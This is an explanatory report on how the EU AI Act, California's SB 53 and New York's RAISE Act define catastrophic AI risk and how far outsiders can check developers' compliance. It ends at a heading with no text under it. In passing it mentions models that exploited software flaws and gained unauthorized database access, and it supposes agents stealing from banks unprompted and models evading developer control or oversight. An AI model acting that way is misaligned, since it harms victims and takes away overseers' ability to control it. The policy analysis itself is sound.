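# How the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make catastrophic risk duties checkable

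## The three laws and four ways to check a duty

Three laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to manage the risk that a model contributes to very large-scale harm. They are the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Under each, a company must assess the risk, write down how it controls that risk and tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. The company holds most of the evidence of how well it does these things, so a duty is more useful if somebody else can check it. The three laws differ a good deal in how far they allow that.

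### Frontier models and the missing record

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text, images or other data and can then do many different tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. The most capable of these models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are usually called "frontier models". Lawmakers need something they can count, so all three laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, to identify them.

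Nobody has figures for catastrophes from AI models like those insurers use to price fire cover, which come from the many houses that burn every year. A few years without a catastrophe prove little. If developers had released fifty frontier models and none had caused a disaster, the true rate could still be about 6% per model at 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). This calculation also assumes that the fifty models are alike, but each new model may be able to do things that its predecessors could not.

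The evidence has to come instead from tests of what a model can do, from near misses, and from reasoning about how a harm might come about. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. It notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Such events make some of the risks less hypothetical, but they don't establish how likely the worst outcomes are. The report describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify what the developers claim. That verification is harder to deliver than the developers' risk management and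 disclosure.

### The three regimes

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act cover general-purpose models. The heaviest duties in these articles fall on providers (the Act's word for developers that put a model on the market) whose models carry *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) lists four duties under Article 55(1): evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report *serious incidents*, and keep the model secure. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these articles.

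The European duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed a large part of the AI Act. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that the postponement concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, rather than the duties described here.

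California came next, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers *catastrophic risk*, roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

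Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, when there was already an agreement to change it. In an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the text with one close to California's, much of it word for word. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office within the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, will administer the law, and on 10 November 2026 the state opened the portal where large developers must register. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and, according to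 The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), adds independent audits of compliance.

| | AI Act, Articles 51–55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
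| Authority that receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |

A *framework* is a developer's written set of rules for assessing and reducing these risks across all its models, and all three regimes require one in some form. In the two states, a developer also publishes a *transparency report* when it releases a model. The closest EU equivalent is the *Model Report*, which goes to the AI Office and must justify why the model's risks are acceptable. Developers must report *serious incidents* in the EU and *critical safety incidents* in the states.

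### Who has to comply, and who can tell

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. In 2025, CSET placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class, so the Act covers models well behind today's best.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and make it part of the definition, so developers cannot rebut it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.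 It becomes a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a framework, summarize their risk assessments in the transparency report and send the state regular summaries about the models they use internally. A well-funded laboratory with a very capable model but little revenue could therefore release the model in either state without publishing a framework.

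Outsiders can confirm only some of these entry conditions. New York's law applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and anyone there can check online whether a chatbot is available. Revenue is visible when a company or its parent publishes audited accounts, as listed companies do. For private companies, the public often has only press reports and the companies' own announcements.

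Compute is the weakest of the three. An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the figure, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That model would be above the European threshold and below the American one. But developers of closed models often publish neither number, and the formula leaves out the reinforcement learning that the state laws expressly count. No outside measurement can establish how much compute a company intends to use for a training run in progress.

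California's legislators evidently saw this difficulty. Section 22757.14 of SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to consider their "external verifiability", so that parties other than the developer can verify them. The Department must also favor simple tests, and tests that a company can apply before training begins. A compute threshold fits both preferences but is hard for outsiders to verify, so the Department may have to trade one aim against another. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

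Until that happens, developers classify themselves. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises them to prepare a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. New York's registration duty is only a limited check on these classifications. The statute requires the disclosure statement to identify the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its training compute, although DIGIT may demand more. The register also doesn't identify developers that should have filed but didn't.

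Critics in Europe have a similar worry. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. The signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Self-declaration matters little for deciding whether the best-known developers are covered, since nobody seriously doubts that OpenAI or Google is. It could matter a great deal for a laboratory close to the threshold, or for a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use.

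### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The AI Act contains little detail on how a provider should "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters concern general-purpose models as a whole. The third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns only models with systemic risk, and "the Code" below refers to that chapter.

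A developer that signs the Code is a *signatory*. It commits to a framework with *risk tiers*, which are levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. As a model reaches each tier, stronger safeguards apply. The signatory also commits to a Model Report for each model and, in some circumstances, to bringing in an *independent external evaluator*. This is a tester that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control.

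The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the Code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory who followed every measure had breached the Act. CSET therefore overstated the Code's effect in 2025 when it wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", so that regulators will take adherence as proof of compliance. Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards, which are more formal technical standards, and lets providers rely on a code of practice until such a standard exists.

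By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 developers that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list had 28 names in April 2026, but by September eight were no longer on it and one had been added. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

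A developer that stays out of the Code still has to obey the Act. xAI must show through "alternative adequate means" that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta must do so for every duty that applies to its models. What counts as adequate is not settled in advance. CSET suggests that the Code indicates the depth and rigor regulators will expect from every developer, which seems right in practice. Still, an outsider can check a signatory's conduct against the Code's specific public commitments, but has only the general words of the Act for a non-signatory, unless the company publishes its own method.

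### Four checks

People tend to conflate four questions when they ask whether a company complies, and it helps to separate them. Suppose a town requires every restaurant to file a hygiene plan with the council.

The *filing* check establishes whether the restaurant filed a plan. A clerk can find that in the register, and so can a customer if the register is public.

The *content* check is whether the plan covers what the rules list: fridge temperatures, cleaning, allergens and sick staff. It requires a careful reader who has both the rules and the full plan. A customer who receives only a summary or a redacted copy can do part of the check.

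Reading the plan is no longer enough for the *truth* check. If the plan says that the cook measures the fridge every morning and that the fridge stays cold, someone has to verify both claims by taking a thermometer into the kitchen, looking at the daily log or talking to the staff. The check covers whether what the restaurant wrote is accurate and whether it did what it promised.

The last check is for *adequacy*, meaning whether the remaining risk of food poisoning is low enough. A restaurant can file a complete plan, describe its kitchen honestly, follow the plan exactly and still make people ill because the plan allowed the fridge to be too warm. To judge adequacy, an inspector needs a standard that the restaurant did not write and some knowledge of how temperature relates to illness.

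The following sections apply these checks to each duty in the three laws. For AI models, the filing check is usually easy, and the content check depends on how much of a document the reader may see. Checking truth requires access to the developer's records, its employees or the model. Checking adequacy is harder still. Food inspectors can rely on long experience of food poisoning and on official temperature limits. Inspectors of frontier models have no record of past disasters to draw on, and authorities would have to define the risk before setting an acceptable limit.

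## How each law defines the risk

California and New York define the risk with a casualty figure, a damage figure and a closed list of three things a model might do. The European definition contains no figures, and developers who follow the Code must look for risks beyond the ones it names. This difference affects how much an outsider can check, and it means one law can cover a disaster that another does not.

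### The state definition, part by part

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a definition of catastrophic risk to the state's Business and Professions Code, in section 22757.11. The definition is one long sentence, and almost every phrase in it can determine whether a developer has to address a given danger.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the statute defines neither word. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is big enough to matter to a decision. A far-fetched chain of events doesn't qualify, but the statute doesn't specify what counts as far-fetched.

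The risk must come from the company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The definition is therefore not limited to public release. "Use" includes running a model only for the company's own engineers, and "storage" includes keeping the weights on a server, so the definition can also cover the risk that someone steals and misuses them.

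The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it needn't be the only or main cause. If a terrorist making a nerve agent uses a model to solve the one step he couldn't, the model has probably contributed materially, even though he did everything else himself. If the model only translated his list of supplies, it probably hasn't.

The harm must involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. Property may be tangible or intangible, which plausibly includes data and trade secrets as well as buildings and money. The statute does not define serious injury or provide a method for valuing a loss, so it is unclear whether the losses from a cyberattack include lost sales and the cost of repairing systems, or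 only the property that the attack destroyed.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", another term without a definition. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
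- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers cyberattacks and crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but it covers a model's help with weapons even when a person directs every step of the project.

### What the states exclude

Even a risk that meets all these conditions is excluded if it comes from information that the public can already find, in substantially similar form, in a source other than a foundation model. For example, a developer need not count the risk from a recipe its model provides if a chemistry textbook contains the same recipe. Developers cannot claim this exclusion merely because another developer's foundation model provides the same information.

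It is harder to decide when a model's help is "substantially similar" to scattered papers. A model might combine the papers, adapt the method to the user's equipment and explain why the first attempt failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, *SB 53* (2025), contrasts a search engine that points to information about deadly pathogens with a model that guides a user through making one. This suggests that legislators did not mean the exclusion to cover step-by-step guidance, but the statute does not settle the question.

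The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as lawful military use of a model, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The second exclusion adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

Losses in equity value don't count as property damage. If an attack destroys $300 million of equipment and the victim's shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts, and the incident stays below the threshold.

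The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its three exclusions word for word, apart from the way it writes numbers. California's legislative findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, while New York's refer to catastrophic risks without examples. That difference should rarely matter, because the definitions are the same.

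### The European definition

The AI Act's general definition of risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page that reproduces the Act's definitions. Article 3(65) then narrows this to systemic risk.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) draws three essential characteristics of the risk from that article. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

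The harm need not be economic, despite the word "market". The impact may follow from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Signatories of the Code must search for risks to each of these five subjects.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A skill that only the best model has this year may be common in two years. The danger it creates would then be harder to call "specific" to the frontier, even if it were as great as before.

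The word "specific" may make the definition narrower than its list of subjects suggests. Models well behind the frontier can discriminate against job applicants or produce sexual images of people without their consent, so a developer could argue that these harms are not specific to its most advanced model. However, the Code gives both as examples for signatories to consider.

### The Code's four risks and the search for others

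A developer with only Article 3(65) to go on would struggle to decide what to test, because the article has no casualty or damage figure. The Code reduces the problem by specifying four systemic risks that signatories must always identify:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model enables an attack or an accident, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use a weapon.
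- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

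Signatories must then list other possible risks from the five types of risk. The Code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Signatories must consider what they know about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.

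Signatories then analyze each candidate risk. They consider whether it has the three essential characteristics, and they assess others that make a risk more worrying: how quickly the harm could occur, whether it could set off other harms, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause a disproportionate amount of it. They also examine possible sources of the risk. Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight or automating AI research, and 10 tendencies, including "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to the law). Another 13 entries concern a model's design and surroundings, such as its access to tools and its number of users.

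On this basis, the signatory decides which candidate risks are systemic. It then writes scenarios for how each systemic risk, including the four specified ones, might lead to harm.

The Model Report must describe how the signatory identified the risks, so the AI Office can check whether the signatory followed these steps. The Office would find it much harder to check whether the signatory was right to drop a candidate risk. A signatory could list forty candidates, reject them all and still appear to have followed the process. The Code tells signatories to resolve doubts about these lists in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm. An official who disagreed with a rejection would have to show that the reasoning for it was poor.

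### A size of harm without a probability

The state figures of 50 people and $1 billion measure how bad an incident would be, not how likely it must be. Three imaginary models show what this leaves open. Over the next year, model A has a one in ten chance of contributing to an incident that seriously injures 60 people. Model B has a one in a million chance of contributing to the same incident. Model C is almost certain to contribute to an incident that seriously injures 40. Multiplying probability by the number of people gives the expected number of injuries:

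- Model A: 0.1 × 60 = 6
- Model B: 0.000001 × 60 = 0.00006
- Model C: about 1 × 40 = 40

Model C has by far the highest expected harm, but it falls outside the definition because 40 is below the threshold of 50. Model A probably falls inside. Model B does so only if a one-in-a-million chance counts as "material", and neither state defines that word with a number.

The European definition includes probability, through the Act's general definition of risk, but sets no minimum. The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but allows them to do so in words. Its examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a matrix that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. With the same evidence, one developer could call a risk "moderate" and another could call it "critical", and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

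The figures in the state laws become useful after a disaster, when hospitals and coroners can count the injured and the dead, and insurers, auditors and courts can estimate property damage. People would then have a number to start from, though they would still argue about how much the model contributed and where one incident ended and another began.

Before a disaster, the threshold of 50 people is much less precise than it looks, because somebody has to predict the number of casualties. Whether a model's help would lead to 5 casualties or 500 depends on who uses it, what they attempt and how well the emergency services respond. The developer makes this prediction first. Others can examine the assumptions behind it, but they have no actual casualty count to compare it with.

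### Four invented cases

The differences between the definitions are easier to see in particular cases. Each case below involves a foreseeable and material risk and a model that would materially contribute to the harm, so only the rest of each definition is in dispute. The results are readings of the texts, not rulings. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and courts would also settle the meaning of the state laws.

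In the first case, a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in payment systems and write the software that exploits them. The gang members choose every target and approve every step, and the attack destroys $2 billion of property. The loss is twice the state threshold, but the attack falls outside the state definition because people directed it. If the gang had given a single instruction and left the model to run the attack for a week, the state might argue that the supervision was no longer "meaningful". The clause on evading control doesn't seem to apply, since the model did what its user wanted. The EU covers the case as cyber offence, regardless of who directs the attack.

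Suppose that software agents, which use a model to plan and carry out tasks, steal $200 million from each of ten banks without being told to. The thefts are separate operations over a year. Autonomous theft is on the state list, and the total is $2 billion. But the threshold applies to "a single incident", and each theft reaches only a fifth of it, so none of them qualifies. An attorney general could argue that a shared flaw in the model made the thefts one incident, but this would be difficult if the victims, dates and methods were different.

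The EU definition probably covers the thefts, but this is less certain. If the agents hacked the banks on a large scale, the risk would fall under cyber offence, and if nobody could stop them, it would fall under loss of control. If they only deceived bank staff, the signatory would have to consider the risk under economic security. Ten thefts through one widely used model fit the idea of harm that spreads at scale, but a developer could dispute whether $2 billion is a "significant impact" on a market as large as the EU's.

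In the third case, a political group uses a model to hold personalized conversations with ten million voters under false identities, and this changes the result of an election. Nobody is injured and no property is lost, so the state definition does not apply. Even if riots after the election killed 60 people, the definition would still not apply, because persuasion is not one of the three kinds of conduct it lists. In the EU, the campaign counts as harmful manipulation of a large population, one of the four specified risks.

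In the final example, a model coaches an amateur through making a toxic gas that could seriously injure 500 people. Both definitions cover this. Under the state laws, the help is "expert-level assistance" with a chemical weapon, and the number of serious injuries is well above 50. Those laws would no longer cover the case if most of the injuries were mild, or if the public could already find substantially similar instructions. The European definition doesn't depend on a casualty count, and the Code has no separate exclusion for public information, but a developer could still argue that a model that only repeats a textbook doesn't significantly lower the barrier to an attack.

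| Case | State definition | Deciding words | EU definition | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed cyberattack, $2 billion | Outside | "no meaningful human oversight" | Inside | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" |
| Ten autonomous thefts of $200 million | Outside | "a single incident" | Probably inside | "significant impact"; "at scale" |
| Population-scale election manipulation | Outside | "death", "injury", "property"; no listed conduct | Inside | "targeting large populations" |
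| Weapon assistance that could seriously injure 500 | Inside | "expert-level assistance" | Inside | "lowering the barriers to entry" |

### A closed list or an open one

California adopted its closed list after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, in 2024. He wrote that any California approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a group of experts, who advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk that models add to what society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines.

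The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this idea to justify the choice of the three kinds of conduct, reasoning that each used to require expert knowledge. Launching a large cyberattack, for example, once took a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malicious software and find the weaknesses by itself.

Other changes narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis. Legislators folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk, and added the exemptions for public information, federal activity and equity losses. The exemption for public information fits the marginal-risk approach well, since a model adds little by repeating what people can already find in a library. The analysis gives no comparable reason for the other two exemptions.

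Marginal risk does not explain why manipulation is missing from the list, since search engines surely could not persuade millions of people individually and at the same time. The same analysis treats manipulation as a serious danger. It cites deepfakes in election campaigns, research in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, and a secret experiment in which chatbots posed as real users on Reddit, and it warns that such exploitation at scale could undermine democratic institutions. A more practical defense of the omission is that authorities can count deaths and dollars but would find it very hard to measure how far a model had distorted an election.

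The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued in a joint letter that the bill ignored companies that modify somebody else's model and may make it more dangerous. They wanted the original developer's duties to end once an unaffiliated company had substantially modified the model. The material contribution requirement only partly meets this concern, because a developer could still have contributed materially by building a model that others could easily alter. The groups also called the test for protecting whistleblowers, a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, "inherently subjective". This seems right, because a damage threshold makes the severity of the harm more definite but not its probability.

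The European Code justifies its open list on different grounds. It invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Signatories are also meant to read the Code in light of its purpose, so that it stays relevant as models change. A closed list can contain only the dangers that legislators thought of, or could agree on, when they voted.

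The regimes also differ in how easily new risks can be added. In the EU, the AI Office can send signatories information about a new risk, which they must consider when they list candidate risks. In California, only the legislature can add to the three kinds of conduct. The state Department of Technology's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law is slightly more flexible because, from 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report that can recommend changes to any part of it, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

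The main argument against an open list is that developers cannot be sure when they have searched enough, and regulators cannot easily prove that they haven't. Governor Hochul's objection to vague obligations in the first RAISE Act reflects a similar concern. If a developer's framework omits autonomous cyberattacks, a reader can quickly spot the gap by checking the state definition. Under an open list, it is much harder to show that omitting a risk, such as one to non-human welfare, is a breach.

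The Code partly answers this by combining a fixed minimum with an open search. An outsider with the right documents can check whether a signatory covered the four specified risks as easily as a Californian can check the three kinds of conduct. The open search adds paperwork, along with duties that are harder to verify, but it doesn't weaken the check on the four specified risks. The combination therefore seems better than a closed list alone. A company operating in all three places may assess election manipulation in its Model Report to the AI Office and leave it out of its transparency reports in California and New York.

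## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of the three regimes sets a limit on a model's risk, such as a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe. The developer makes the first judgment about how much risk is too much. The Code makes signatories reach that judgment through a fixed procedure and forbids them to proceed if they find the risk unacceptable. The state laws require developers to explain how they decide. Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed a stricter rule, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but neither state kept it.

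### From scenario to decision

A signatory starts by writing scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified. In one scenario, a person with no laboratory training asks a model for help growing a dangerous virus, and the model corrects his mistakes until he succeeds. The signatory decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and level of detail are "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define that word as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk.

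The signatory then models the risk by working out the steps that lead from the model to the harm. In the virus scenario, somebody must want to cause an outbreak, then obtain the materials, grow the virus and release it. Separating these steps shows where the model makes a difference, and therefore what the signatory should test.

The next step is to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Suppose the signatory puts the chance that somebody seriously tries this in a given year at 10%, the chance that the model gets him through the laboratory work at 5%, and the chance that he then causes an outbreak at 20%:

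0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

The calculation gives a risk of one in a thousand per year. An official who sees it can ask why the middle figure is 5% and work out that 15% would triple the result. But Measure 3.4 of the Code also allows an estimate in words, and if the signatory just calls the risk "low", the official has no calculation to redo.

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to set criteria against which to compare each risk. For each of the four specified risks, it must define risk tiers based on what a model can do. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a signatory whose model reaches the highest tier has to add another.

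*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might allow the chance that criminals use a model to cause a certain amount of damage to rise by no more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper describes risk thresholds as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The Code requires capability thresholds and leaves risk thresholds optional.

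This omission matters because defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) points out in a report on risk tiers. A signatory can write a capability tier without making that decision openly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the Code with companies' own frameworks, describes Measure 4.1 as requiring measurable "thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The published text is weaker because it requires measurable tiers but lets the signatory explain in words why a given tier leaves the risk acceptable.

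The signatory must also include a safety margin when it compares the model with its tiers. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the tests, that the testers failed to bring out everything it can do, and that users find ways around the safeguards. Again, the margin must be "appropriate", but the Code sets no minimum size.

The signatory must explain in its framework how using the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. In its Model Report, it must apply that argument to the particular model, describe the margin and list foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail.

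Both documents must cover the overall risk as well as each risk separately, because small risks add up. If four independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%. A signatory that accepts each 1% risk has not yet shown that the combined risk is acceptable. The Code has no method for combining four risks that a signatory has described only as "moderate".

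Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going further. It may also have to hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from the market. However, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that models trained and used only inside a company fall outside the Code, because the AI Act regulates models placed on the EU market.

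### What the states require instead

California requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten matters. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, these include defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments. They also include reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

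New York has the same list, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter. A developer in California might satisfy the law by writing that it consults experts and considers test results before every release. In New York it would probably have to specify which experts, which tests, and what sort of result would change the decision. The policy it describes could still be very permissive.

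Neither California nor New York requires a developer to estimate a probability, make its thresholds measurable, justify where it sets them or add a safety margin. Both laws mention the adequacy of mitigations, but only as something the developer reviews.

New York forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This condition concerns paperwork and fees, so a developer can meet it however dangerous its model is. DIGIT can also make rules to implement the law, and the New York State Senate's text mentions further reporting and publication requirements. The text doesn't mention a limit on risk, and a developer would have a good argument that DIGIT could not introduce one by regulation.

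State law can still block a release indirectly, because developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one is a breach. But the developer chooses the wording of that commitment and could have made it vaguer.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25% on defining risk tolerances. The developers' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. The developers chose this wording themselves, and the state laws largely allow them to keep doing so.

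### One test result under both rules

An invented example shows how much depends on the developer's choices. A company wants to know whether its model could help beginners to make a biological weapon. It recruits 50 people with no laboratory training and asks them to complete a proxy task, a harmless piece of laboratory work that needs similar skills, with the model's help. The company's framework says that the model reaches a risk tier when 30% of such novices succeed. In the test 11 of the 50 succeed, which is 22%. The framework also includes a safety margin of 10 percentage points:

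22% + 10 points = 32%

This is above 30%, so the company must treat the tier as reached.

Under the Code, the framework has to specify what follows when a model reaches a tier, because reaching one doesn't automatically make the risk unacceptable. Suppose the framework treats the risk as unacceptable unless the company has strong protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block requests for help with dangerous viruses. The company then cannot release the model until it has put both in place, assessed the risks again and written a justification for the AI Office. It has to show that people who want to misuse the model's ability are unlikely to get at it. The 22% doesn't have to fall, since filters don't remove the ability itself.

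The state laws don't require the margin. If the company's published framework contains only the 30% threshold, the model is below it at 22%, and the company may release it without the filters. It must first carry out whatever review its framework describes, and it must summarize the assessment and the results in its transparency report. But if the framework also contains the 10-point margin, the company must follow it, so the tier counts as reached in California and New York too. A company that uses one framework everywhere would probably include the margin, so the Code may affect releases in the two states.

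| Figure in the example | Where it came from | What limits the choice under the Code | What limits it under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier at 30% | The developer chose it | Tier must be measurable, appropriate and justified | Developer must describe how it defines thresholds |
| 50 participants | The developer chose it | Tests must be at least state of the art | Developer must describe how it assesses thresholds |
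| 22% success | The developer measured it, in a test of its own design | The same testing standard | Developer must not make materially false statements about the risk |
| Margin of 10 points | The developer chose it | Must be appropriate and allow for listed uncertainties | No margin required |

Small changes in these choices reverse the result. With a margin of 7 points, the total is 29% and the model stays below the tier. The model also stays below if the margin stays at 10 points but the tier is set at 35%. In either case, the company could release the model without the extra safeguards, as long as its other risks were acceptable.

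An outsider with the right data can test some of these choices. When 11 of 50 people succeed, the standard error is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 50, or about 5.9 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be about 11 points higher or lower than 22%. A margin of 10 points doesn't quite cover the random variation from choosing participants, and it leaves nothing for the errors that the Code lists, such as later improvements to the model. The AI Office could reasonably argue that the margin is not "appropriate". The company could respond by testing more people, since 200 participants with the same success rate would reduce the uncertainty to about 6 points either way.

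No similar calculation shows whether 30% was the right threshold for the tier. That depends partly on how many novices would succeed with only a search engine. The model adds very little if 20% would, but a great deal if only 2% would. The right threshold also depends on how many people would attempt the task outside a test, on which there is little evidence, and on how much harm a success would do. Finally, it depends on how much of that harm society should tolerate, which even perfect evidence would not settle.

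### The rules that California and New York dropped

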